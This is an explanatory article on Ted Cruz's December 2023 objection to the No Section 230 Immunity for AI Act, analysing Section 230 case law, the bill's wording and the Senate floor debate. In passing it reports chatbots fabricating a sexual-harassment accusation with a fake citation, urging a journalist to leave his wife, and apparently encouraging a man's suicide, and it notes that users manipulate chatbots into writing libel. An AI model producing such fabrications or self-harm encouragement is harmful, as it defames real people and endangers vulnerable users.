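# Ted Cruz's objection to the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, December 2023

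## Section 230 and whether it covers what an AI generates

On 13 December 2023 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the US Senate to pass the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the recorded vote and fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, ended the attempt by objecting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Hawley had written the bill, S. 1993, with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would have stopped companies from using Section 230, the main US law on liability for online content, as a defense against claims involving generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt.

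How much the bill would have changed depends on whether Section 230 already covers AI-generated output. Legal experts have disagreed about that since early 2023.

### The text and where it came from

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, is best known for subsection (c)(1), which bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that lets many users reach a server, such as a website, a social network or an internet provider. This protection matters because defamation law holds a publisher liable for a false and damaging statement much as it does the author. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who posted it, but not Meta.

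Under subsection (c)(2)(A), a service is not liable if it acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects the material.

The AI dispute depends on the statute's definition of an information content provider, which is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A company can be both a service and a content provider, so a newspaper's website has immunity for its readers' comments but not for its own articles. The statute also lists exceptions, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims, but none mentions AI.

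The law began as a 1995 House bill by Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, according to *Section 230* (2019), a briefing by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They were responding to cases like *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, in which a New York trial court held that an online service had made itself a publisher by moderating its message boards. Under that reasoning, a service faced more legal risk if it moderated posts than if it removed nothing.

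Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called Section 230(c)(2) very reasonable in the *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) to the Senate Commerce Committee. He also set out the view that (c)(1) was never needed, because judges could have worked out the rules for third-party content case by case. That view understates the importance of (c)(1). The New York court's mistake was to call Prodigy a publisher, and (c)(1) forbids that label.

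Nobody disputes that courts then read (c)(1) broadly. Before 1996 the law distinguished publishers from distributors such as bookshops, which were liable only if they knew about the harmful material and went on supplying it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred distributor claims too, so a service kept its immunity even if someone told it about a specific harmful post and it did nothing. Carson said later decisions stretched the immunity to algorithmic amplification and product design. Carson thinks the text plainly excludes AI output but wants Congress to legislate anyway, because *Zeran* is an example of courts extending immunity under a text that looked plain.

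### The test courts use

Read literally, "in part" would strip a website of immunity even for something as minor as choosing the font. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service published two weeks after Cruz's objection, describes how a number of courts have read the phrase more narrowly. Under their "material contribution" test, a service that helps produce or display content loses immunity only if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

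The leading example is a housing case against Roommates.com, in which the Ninth Circuit gave the site only partial immunity. The site was immune for discriminatory comments that users wrote in an open text box describing the roommate they wanted. It was not immune for its search and email systems, which limited the listings people saw by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children, because those systems were its own contribution to the alleged discrimination. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold the information in them. Other people had supplied the records, but the court held that the site had helped develop the unlawful content by soliciting it.

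The court in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* reached the opposite result. A man searched for his own name on Google and found an entry that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had removed spaces and changed the font in text from elsewhere, and the court held that these automated edits had not materially contributed to the alleged defamation.

### Whose content is a chatbot's answer?

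Carson argues that Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's answers because it protects a service from liability for information provided by "another", and the user provides only a prompt. The company has already selected the data for its large language model (a system that learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next), fine-tuned the model (trained it further towards the behaviour the company wants) and set the terms on which it runs. The model then writes the answer, so Carson considers the company responsible "in significant measure" for creating it. Carson grants that Section 230 may still protect a platform that merely hosts posts its users made with AI tools.

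Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar then at the University of North Carolina, had come to the same conclusion three years earlier. In *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT*, Perault (2023) predicted that generative AI products would not get the protection that earlier online services had.

This argument is incomplete, because selecting data and training a model show only that the company helped to make the answer, and the courts' test is whether it helped with the unlawful part. Training a model on a large share of the public internet does not by itself contribute to any particular libel, so whether the company contributed depends on the answer in question.

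Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made the fullest early case for immunity in a March 2023 essay for the website Techdirt. Miers argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that its output then depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", in a line GZERO Media quotes. The other input is text that other people put online, so on this view third parties supply all the material and the company supplies only a process for combining it. Gizmodo reported that Miers compared ChatGPT to ordinary search engines and to autocomplete.

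Case law supports the comparison. Federal appeals courts have held that Section 230 shields search engines from claims over their results, and the Congressional Research Service found two federal trial courts that had extended this to suggested search terms. In one of those cases, the name of an impotence drug appeared after the plaintiff's name. The court reasoned that the suggestion showed only that other websites and users had connected the two, so the content was theirs. A language model also predicts likely next words. The Congressional Research Service adds that some scholars have argued such a process could count as a "neutral tool", since the same procedure produces lawful text for one user and defamation for another. Defenders of immunity can also cite the statute's definition of an interactive computer service, which includes software that will "pick, choose, analyze, or digest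 content".

The analogy to autocomplete is weaker than it looks. The autocomplete rulings relied on the suggested phrase coming from what other people had written or typed, but a chatbot can link a name to an accusation that nobody ever made.

Miers's essay nevertheless won over much of the civil-liberties and free-market side. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* called it convincing, and *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, called it persuasive. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued mainly from consequences. Its *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* said S. 1993 could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts". Two days before Hawley's request, R Street Institute (2023) also signed a coalition letter warning the Senate's leaders of harm to free expression,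 content moderation and innovation. These may be good reasons for Congress to grant an immunity, but they are not evidence that it did so in 1996.

Miers has since changed her position. By January 2026 she was a law professor at the University of Akron, and she told Reason, in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), that chatbots express their developers' own editorial framing, which makes providers "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230. She now favours a new immunity built for AI, and she doubts that a company should be liable when a user deliberately gets round reasonable safeguards. The 2023 argument has lost its most prominent advocate, which leaves it with less support than it had when Cruz objected but does not refute it.

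### Three answers, three results

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "AI output" as one thing. The scholars Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, place generative AI products on a spectrum from "a retrieval search engine", which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to "a creative engine". The same chatbot can act as either at different times.

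Suppose first that a user asks about John Doe, and the chatbot quotes a web page word for word: "John Doe is a shoplifter." The page is wrong. The case for immunity is strong here because someone else wrote the sentence and the software passed it on. The training and tuning on Carson's list do not change that. Even Eric Schnapper, the lawyer trying to hold Google liable in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos, conceded the point for search engines. When Justice Elena Kagan asked about search engines in general, he brought up a snippet with the same accusation and said the company would not be liable "because they didn't write that", according to the Court's transcript.

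Now suppose the page reports that Doe was acquitted, but the chatbot's summary says he was convicted. Under the material contribution test, the falsehood looks like the company's own contribution, because it appears only in a new sentence the chatbot wrote. A defender of immunity can point out that "digest" is in the statute and that *O'Kroley* also involved a misleading result, but Google's software in that case had only trimmed and reformatted other people's text. In a real dispute from 2023, a man sued Microsoft because an AI-written summary on its Bing search engine had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact may have been true of one of them, but combining the facts caused the harm. The Congressional Research Service thought a court might liken this to *Accusearch*. A court might also treat Bing as a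 search engine that had sorted its results badly. Of the three outputs, this is the one a judge could most easily decide either way.

The third answer is entirely invented. In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT falsely said that a real law professor had sexually harassed a student, and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Asked about the case in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023), Cox said that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that". The case for immunity is weakest here because, if the user asked a neutral question, the accusation came from neither the prompt nor the training text. That leaves the company as the source, unless the law treats the chatbot as a separate speaker. Treating it that way would leave the professor with nobody to sue, a result the law professor Eugene Volokh objected to in 2023, as Reason recounts.

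A user who deliberately prompts a chatbot for a libel complicates this, because the accusation then does begin with the prompt. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) describes AI output as attributable neither to the user alone nor to the chatbot alone. Shared authorship would not automatically protect the company, given the words "in part" in Section 230, but if the user dictated the lie and the model only corrected the grammar, the material contribution was arguably the user's.

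### What had been said by the end of 2023

When Cruz objected, no court had decided whether Section 230 covers what an AI generates. Senators had only a handful of remarks to go on, some of which have since been exaggerated.

The most famous remark on this question is Justice Neil Gorsuch's, from the *Gonzalez* argument in February 2023. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, Gorsuch was asking Schnapper where sorting content ends and providing it begins, and he used AI as an illustration. He said it "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, "and that is not protected". He then said "let's assume that's right" and turned to YouTube's recommendations. Lawfare introduced a podcast on the subject by saying that Gorsuch had asked whether Section 230 applies to a model like ChatGPT, but his remark was a premise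 in a question about something else. It still suggests which way he leaned. The Court decided the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, were blunter. They said the law does not protect anyone who creates or develops content, "even in part", and that applications such as ChatGPT create content by definition. Courts do not have to follow what legislators say a statute means 27 years later, and the article does not mention the material contribution test. Still, neither man is hostile to the law, and Cox sat on the board of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies.

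On 16 May 2023, four weeks before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, their Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the industry. The clearest answer on Section 230 came when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether OpenAI was claiming that the law applied to its tool. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman replied, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." Pressed on whether the company claimed any such protection, he said, "No, I don't think we're saying anything like that." Montgomery told Graham that IBM was not a platform company and had long advocated a reasonable care standard.

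Hawley asked Altman why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies, and Altman asked whether they couldn't already. "Well, you're not protected by Section 230," Hawley said, but he explained that there was no federal right to sue. Marcus disagreed about Section 230, telling Hawley that nobody knew whether it applied. Hawley answered that Congress could easily say it did not.

Altman's answers expressed his attitude but did not waive any legal defense, so OpenAI's lawyers could still raise Section 230 later. In the same exchange, he told Graham that whether an injured person could sue OpenAI was beyond his legal expertise. The Congressional Research Service noted that OpenAI had elsewhere described the "content" of a ChatGPT interaction as including both the user's inputs and the machine's outputs. Miers's 2023 argument starts from a similar premise.

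The research staff declined to predict which side would win. They expected judges to look closely at how a particular product had generated a particular output, and to reach different results in different cases. At the end of December 2023, two defamation suits over chatbot output were pending, the one against Microsoft and another that a radio host had brought against OpenAI, and no defendant in either suit had yet invoked Section 230. Congress could wait for the courts to rule or amend the statute, the staff wrote, and they gave S. 1993 as an example of an amendment.

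## What the bill's wording would have changed

S. 1993 would have added two paragraphs to Section 230. Paragraph (e)(6) would have removed immunity for certain claims, and paragraph (f)(5) would have defined generative AI. Much of the argument over the bill comes from the word "involves" in (e)(6) and the word "and" in (f)(5).

### The exception

Paragraph (e)(6) of the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would have barred a company that runs an interactive computer service from using Section 230, except (c)(2)(A), to defeat a civil claim or criminal charge if the conduct at issue "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by that service.

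The paragraph applies to both federal and state law. In criminal cases, it would have removed immunity only from state charges, because Section 230 already has no effect on federal criminal law. The change matters more in civil cases, since people who sue over online content mostly rely on state law, such as defamation or negligence.

The bill keeps the good-faith protection in Section 230(c)(2)(A), which helps a platform whose AI removes too much. That protection does not cover a platform whose AI fails to remove a libelous post, because it applies only to restricting content.

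Users would have kept their immunity, because the bill's proposed paragraph (e)(6) covered only providers. Someone who forwarded a chatbot's false claim about a neighbour could still have argued that the words came from another source, but the company running the chatbot could not have.

A company provides generative AI when it offers the public a chatbot or an image tool, and uses it when it runs the AI for its own purposes, such as screening posts. The press release announcing the bill, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), said it would strip immunity "from AI companies", but the bill's text is not limited to them. The Congressional Research Service also read the bill as covering any claim that involves a provider's own use of generative AI, so a small web forum that used AI could lose immunity from such claims.

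How much immunity a provider would lose under the bill depends on the word "involves". A libel claim might involve AI because AI wrote the libel, corrected the spelling in a user's libel, or recommended the post to other people. The bill does not specify how close the connection must be. A defendant could point out that AI has to be part of "the conduct underlying the claim". If someone sues a forum for publishing a libel, the conduct is the publishing, and a spellchecker has little to do with that. This is probably the better reading, but it protects a forum less well if AI decided which posts to show.

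For the exception to apply, the AI must also be the service's own. If someone makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person) with another company's software, the use of AI does not by itself trigger the exception.

The bill would have removed one defense without creating a new cause of action, although the June press release promised to "empower" Americans harmed by generative AI to sue. A plaintiff would still have had to prove a claim under some other law. A politician suing over a chatbot's libel, for example, would have had to show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Congressional Research Service noted that the First Amendment might protect a company even where Section 230 did not. Hawley acknowledged in the Senate that parents who sue "may win; they may not" (Congressional Record, 2023).

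### The definition

Paragraph (f)(5) defines generative AI as an AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. Read literally, "and" means that a system must be able to produce everything on the list. On that reading, the bill would not cover a chatbot that writes only text or a tool that makes only images, including the deepfakes that the sponsors gave as their main example. A company could also avoid the bill by offering its text and image models as separate systems.

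A court would probably read the list as alternatives, since the literal reading defeats the bill's evident purpose. But a defendant facing a large claim would certainly argue for the literal reading, and the sponsors could have changed "and" to "or" without giving anything up.

The phrase "capable of" causes the opposite problem, because it covers systems based on what they could do, regardless of what they did in the case at hand. A language model used only to label posts as acceptable or unacceptable can also write an essay, so it would count as generative AI under the bill.

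### Six cases

The table assumes a suit for damages under state law and a court that reads "and" as "or". Immunity here means only that Section 230 blocks the claim. A company without immunity may still win the suit.

| Case | Present law | S. 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot defames someone | Disputed; the company's case is weakest if the chatbot invented the accusation | No immunity |
| A user makes a deepfake with a platform's own tool and posts it there | Disputed for making it; probably immune for hosting it | No immunity for making it; disputed for hosting it |
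| A user posts a deepfake made elsewhere | Immune | Immune, but disputed if the platform's own AI recommended or screened the post |
| A platform moderates with AI and misses a defamatory post | Immune | Disputed |
| Autocomplete suggests something defamatory | Probably immune, going by two trial-court rulings | Disputed |
| An AI search summary misstates a page | Disputed | No immunity |

It was an open question whether Section 230 immunity covered chatbots and search summaries, and the bill would have settled it against the companies. Its sponsors said they aimed to "clarify" that the immunity does not apply to claims related to generative AI (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023).

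Deepfakes made with a platform's own tool are a harder case, because the same company may both generate the image and host it. Three Tennessee teenagers have sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that its Grok chatbot turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026) reported in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the suit could test the boundaries of Section 230. Such cases can depend on whether the platform helped make the content. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit against Meta over scam investment ads because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created them, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*.

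AI moderation is the case where the bill might have removed an immunity that platforms clearly have. If a platform's AI reviews a defamatory post and approves it, the victim could argue that the failure to remove it "involves the use" of generative AI. The platform would correctly answer that the AI added nothing to the libel, but the bill does not make immunity depend on that.

### The coalition letter

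This kind of overreach was the main objection in the coalition letter that R Street signed, dated 11 December 2023 and addressed to Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, organized the letter, headed *S. 1993, “No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act”* (2023). It went out before Hawley's planned "hotline", according to TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk*. A hotline is an informal check in which party leaders ask senators whether they would object to passing a bill without a vote.

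The signers came from across the political spectrum. They included civil liberties groups (the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression) and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance and R Street. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the Copia Institute and the Association of Research Libraries also signed, as did three trade groups with a more direct interest: the Chamber of Progress, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA (2023) announced that it had joined on 12 December, a day after the letter's date, so published lists differ. A copy from R Street has ten organizations, and the fullest version has fourteen. Joshua Levine of the American Action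 Forum signed as an individual.

The signers' broadest claim was that the bill would make almost any website or app liable for virtually everything its users post, because so many now use AI to recommend or moderate content. This goes too far, because losing an immunity does not make anyone liable. The claim also relied on a very broad reading of "involves", under which a site could lose immunity merely for offering a grammar tool or screening posts with AI.

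Their example of a musician is more convincing. The musician writes libellous lyrics and uses a platform's AI tool to sing them. The platform would lose its immunity because the song involves its AI, even though the lie is entirely the musician's. That is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' stated purpose. Their press release referred to claims "based on generative AI" and to companies "complicit" in making deepfakes, but a company that supplies a synthetic voice for someone else's words has little complicity in what they say.

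The sponsors could have met this objection by treating a company as the creator of whatever its AI adds to material that other people supplied. The platform would then keep its immunity for the musician's lyrics, and a chatbot company would lose it for an accusation the chatbot made up. The signers also pointed out that users can save an AI image and post it later, so a platform cannot reliably tell which posts came from its own tool, and this wording would not solve that problem. Congress could have limited the exception to suits over generating content, but then a platform would keep its immunity for spreading a deepfake that its own tool had made.

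The signers also thought it perverse that a user who manipulates ChatGPT into writing a libel might be immune for reposting it while OpenAI faced a lawsuit. This example is weak, because a user who manipulates ChatGPT this way has helped create the libel and so would probably not be immune.

State law was a more serious worry. In March 2023 a member of the Texas House introduced a bill to criminalize providing information on how to obtain abortion-inducing drugs. It would also have allowed civil suits against online services that let Texans see material helping them get abortions. The signers said Section 230 would have blocked that law, but S. 1993 would have let Texas enforce it against any service that offers generative AI tools or moderates with them. Ari Cohn, TechFreedom's free speech counsel, called S. 1993 a weapon state legislatures could use against content they dislike.

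Federal judge John Mendez held that Section 230 barred a California law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Under S. 1993, California could have tried to enforce that law, at least against a platform whose own tool had made the deepfake.

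Leaving state law out of the bill would have defeated its purpose, since defamation, negligence and most product liability claims are state claims. Congress could instead have limited the bill's coverage of state law to laws of general application, which bind a newspaper or a toy maker as much as a website. That would have covered an ordinary libel suit but not a suit under a Texas law written for online abortion information.

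The coalition argued that the bill's definition would cover autocomplete, autocorrect and perhaps spellcheckers. The signers quoted (f)(5) with "[content]" in place of the list of media. This removed the "and" that might have excluded all three tools, because they produce only text. It is also doubtful that a spellchecker generates anything "novel". Still, a company deciding whether to offer predictive text would not want to rely on either point. The sponsors never suggested that they wanted to cover spellcheckers, and they could have excluded tools that only correct or complete a user's own words.

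The bill's wording could also have removed (c)(1) immunity for moderation done with AI. The signers observed that courts dismiss most suits over moderation under (c)(1). Under (c)(2)(A), which the bill would have kept, a platform must show that it acted voluntarily and in good faith, and a judge often cannot decide that without evidence. The signers suspected that the bill left only (c)(2)(A) on purpose, since some critics of Section 230 want it to be the only protection for moderation. They also asked how anyone could establish an AI's good faith. But the good faith at issue would be the company's, and a court could examine why the company chose the tool and how it set the rules.

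### Early dismissal and *California v. Meta*

The coalition's last major objection concerned the cost of litigation. Section 230 often lets a judge dismiss a case before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The signers quoted the Ninth Circuit's warning in the Roommates.com case about "death by ten thousand duck-bites". They said that under S. 1993, a plaintiff could avoid early dismissal just by plausibly alleging that AI was somehow involved, and then press for a settlement even if the claim had no merit.

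The bill's critics were right about how its wording would work. Whether a platform's AI was involved in a particular post is a question of fact, and the platform holds the records. Congress could have required plaintiffs to identify the AI output they blame and give specific reasons for thinking the defendant's system produced it. That would have protected hosts from vague complaints. It would not have spared a chatbot company from discovery over its chatbot's output, but the loss of early dismissal was intended for those claims, because Hawley wanted victims to have "their day in court".

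In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, reduced the protection that Section 230 gives against long lawsuits. The case arose from thousands of suits alleging, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others proceed. Meta appealed at once, arguing that the law gives it immunity from being sued at all, an immunity that a trial would destroy even if Meta later won.

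The three-judge panel disagreed, holding that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not confer immunity from suit. A company that loses a Section 230 argument must therefore normally wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Meta relied on the statute's words "No cause of action may be brought", but the panel read them as overriding inconsistent state laws. It also noted that Congress has explicitly granted immunity from suit in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

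The ruling does not change which claims Section 230 blocks, and trial judges can still dismiss those claims at the start. A company can also ask permission to appeal early, although the trial judge refused Meta's request in an earlier batch of these cases. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), an unpublished decision from 3 November, confirms that early dismissal is still possible. A woman had sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram, and the court upheld the dismissal of her trafficking claim and her claims over age checks and missing warnings. It revived only a claim about Meta's tools for reporting trafficking.

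Critics still consider the loss of immediate appeal serious. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argued that Section 230 works mainly by ending bad cases early. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small hosts would remove lawful posts to avoid years of litigation. She also faulted the panel for ignoring a statement in Roommates.com that Section 230 protects websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". But that court was explaining how to resolve close cases about who created content, not deciding when a company may appeal. The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, explained that repeated appeals can make a case longer and more expensive, which is why the legal system prefers a single appeal at the end.

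The Ninth Circuit had never recognized a right to immediate appeal under Section 230, so companies there lost an argument more than an established protection. But if S. 1993 had become law, the ruling would have made the bill's loosest word, "involved," more consequential. A small forum that failed to convince a trial judge that its spellchecker was not "involved" in a user's libel would normally have had to litigate the whole case before it could appeal that decision.

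## The exchange on the Senate floor, 13 December 2023

Hawley made his request while the Senate was considering the annual defense bill, so the exchange appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), where it takes up less than three pages. Hawley spoke first, and Cruz's objection immediately blocked the request. The two then argued about why courts should police social media but not AI.

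### What Hawley asked for

A Senate bill normally goes to a committee, which can hold hearings and amend the text in a session called a markup. S. 1993 went to the Commerce Committee in June 2023 and stayed there. Hawley asked the Senate to discharge the committee (take the bill away from it), consider the bill immediately, treat it as passed, and rule out any later motion to reconsider.

*The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, explains that senators do so much business by unanimous consent because their rules allow long debates on most bills, and ending one usually takes 60 votes. Another of the service's briefings, *Bypassing Senate Committees*, says the Senate regularly uses the procedure for noncontroversial bills. S. 1993 was controversial, and even if no senator had objected, the House would still have had to pass it.

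No vote took place, although some outlets reported one. Cohen (2023), in *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote*, wrote for the Daily Caller News Foundation that the Senate "shot down" the bill. Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), an entry in a legislation tracker, describes a motion "to force a vote" that the Senate rejected. Hawley was trying to pass the bill without a vote, and one senator stopped him, so the episode does not show how many senators supported the bill. A tracker run by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee.

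Opponents had expected the request for about a week. In a post carried by Above the Law, Techdirt editor Mike Masnick said he had heard that Hawley would try "today or tomorrow". On 7 December, Erwin's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Bill Threatens National Security* predicted an attempt that day and said Hawley's colleagues on the Commerce Committee would block it. The next week, Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill* reported that Hawley had held off and would now try at 5:30 that afternoon, but he did not try then either. Masnick had also heard that Cruz or Senator Rand Paul might object and that no Democrat wanted to, though all of this was rumor.

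### Hawley's case for lawsuits

Hawley argued that technology companies have an immunity no other industry has, and that families harmed by a chatbot therefore cannot sue. He preferred lawsuits to regulation because a parent has the same standing in court as a giant corporation, while in Congress the corporation's lobbyists have more influence than she does. He said his bill contained no new standards and would only make AI companies liable "like any other company".

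The first premise is exaggerated. Hawley called the companies "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do". Masnick, whose Copia Institute had signed the coalition letter, replied in Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* that Section 230 protects individuals as well as companies, and protects nobody for their own speech. Other industries also have special protection. Congress limited suits against gun makers in 2005 and against vaccine makers in 1986, and the vaccine law undercuts Hawley's claim that no drug company had been given such immunity.

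Hawley's claim that parents cannot sue was also too strong. Two people were already suing AI companies for defamation, and neither company had invoked Section 230. Hawley told the Senate that every executive he had asked said Section 230 did not cover their AI. Altman and Montgomery had given less firm answers in May.

The case for leaving the matter to courts is stronger, because a judge looks at an injury that has already happened and Congress does not have to predict every way a chatbot might hurt someone. But the R Street Institute pointed out that the sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, had also proposed a new AI agency and licenses for high-powered systems that summer.

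The bill would have restored equal treatment between chatbot companies and drug companies, which have no Section 230 defense for what they make. But it would have left a forum that offered an AI tool worse off than a forum without one, even in some suits over what its users wrote. Masnick made this second comparison, and he was right, given how loosely the sponsors used the word "involves".

### The examples

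Hawley's first example was a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Masnick objected that Roose had repeatedly prodded the chatbot and that the remarks came very late in a long conversation. He also asked what Roose could have sued for. Telling an adult to leave his wife is generally not unlawful, so removing an immunity would have made no difference.

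Hawley then described a man who killed himself after a chatbot asked why he had not done it sooner. This appears to be the case of a Belgian who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot on an app called Chai. Masnick saw no real cause of action here either. He said nobody could know whether the chatbot had led the man to kill himself, and he warned that blaming third parties for a suicide can give a person in despair another reason to go through with it. These are serious difficulties, but Masnick went too far. American law lets families sue for wrongful death when negligence or a defective product kills someone, and a trial can settle disputes about causation. This example supports Hawley far better than the Bing one because it involves a plausible claim that immunity could block.

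Hawley also said that 58% of "kids" had used generative AI in the past year, and that almost 30% had used it to deal with anxiety or mental health problems, 22% to resolve issues with friends and 16% to handle family conflicts. He gave no source and did not say whether the smaller figures were shares of all children or only of those who used AI. The figures measure use, not harm, and Masnick took them as an argument for better mental health care. But they show that many teenagers were asking chatbots for help with problems where bad advice could be dangerous.

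Hawley kept returning to Johnson & Johnson, which he said stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because people sued. The plaintiffs actually claim that asbestos contaminated the talc in the powder, which the company denies. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the talc version in North America in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, after tens of thousands of people had sued, so the case is decent evidence that lawsuits can change a product. Masnick answered that poisoning children is entirely different from exposing them to speech they dislike. That is fair for most of what a chatbot writes, but it hardly describes a chatbot that encourages suicide. The more important difference is that the baby powder plaintiffs could rely on established product liability law, while S. 1993 would not have settled whether that law applies to a chatbot's words.

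Hawley's last example was companies that collect children's photos from the web and use them to make fake images. Collecting the photos is the company's own conduct, so Section 230 seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to a suit over the collection.

### Cruz's two objections

Cruz, the ranking member of the Commerce Committee's Republican minority, began by agreeing with Hawley that Big Tech was harming children and censoring speech, and that Section 230 was too broad. He objected on procedural grounds that the committee had not considered the bill, marked it up or heard testimony about its likely effects. The committee had sent 22 other bills to the full Senate.

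This was accurate. Hawley could point to his subcommittee's hearing in May, but the bill did not exist yet, so no witness could have commented on its wording. Cruz also had a stronger case than he presented. He mentioned "unintended consequences" without naming any, but he could have cited the bill's definition of generative AI and its use of the word "involves", which are the kind of problems a markup is meant to catch. Hawley did not make his best reply, which was that six months had passed without a hearing on the bill.

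Cruz's substantive objection was that the United States is in a race with China over AI and should not expose its companies to lawsuits across the board. He had made a similar argument in a September statement, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*. In it, he credited the success of American internet companies to Washington's restraint in the 1990s and urged Congress to "pause before we regulate". He also said that many existing laws already applied to AI and that the government should enforce them. Hawley could have used this last point against him, because S. 1993 would have let people sue under existing law. But Cruz's examples were statutes on credit reporting and discrimination, so he may not have been thinking of ordinary injury suits.

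Cruz wanted narrower reform, with censorship as a main target. He feared that repealing Section 230 would lead to more censorship. Masnick agreed with little else in the speech but thought Cruz was right about this, since a host that can be sued over a post has a reason to delete it. Cruz proposed taking the immunity away from large platforms when they censor, though this had little to do with what chatbots tell children. Masnick called the proposal obviously unconstitutional because it would compel websites to carry speech. That conclusion is hasty, because withdrawing a legal benefit is not the same as ordering a site to keep a post up, but a court could well see the withdrawal as a penalty for editorial choices.

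### The sex-trafficking law

Cruz cited the Stop Enabling Sex Trafficking Act as a model for reform. He said it gained 70 Senate cosponsors, received extensive debate in committee and passed with only two senators against. His account is broadly right, but he gave the date as 2017, when Senator Rob Portman introduced the bill and the committee worked on it. The Senate voted 97 to 2 in March 2018 to pass a House bill that had incorporated Portman's text, and President Trump signed it that April. Blumenthal, who co-wrote S. 1993, had been Portman's main Democratic partner.

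The 2018 law is an example of what Cruz could have meant by "targeted". It lifted the immunity for certain claims and state charges about sex trafficking and prostitution, regardless of the technology a website used. S. 1993 would have lifted the immunity for one technology, whatever the alleged wrong. A bill modeled on the 2018 law might have covered chatbots that encourage self-harm, or sexual deepfakes of real people.

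Masnick called the 2018 law a near-total failure that had led to deaths, and noted that many people wanted it repealed. If he is right, hearings and a narrow subject do not guarantee a good law, which weakens Cruz's procedural point as well as his example.

### The $38 billion

Cruz said investors had put over $38 billion into American AI startups in 2023, which he said was more than twice the total for the rest of the world and more than 14 times the figure for China. He named no source. The first ratio is plausible. According to the State of AI (2023) report, US companies took 70% of the world's private AI capital in the first nine months of that year, a little over twice the share of all other countries combined.

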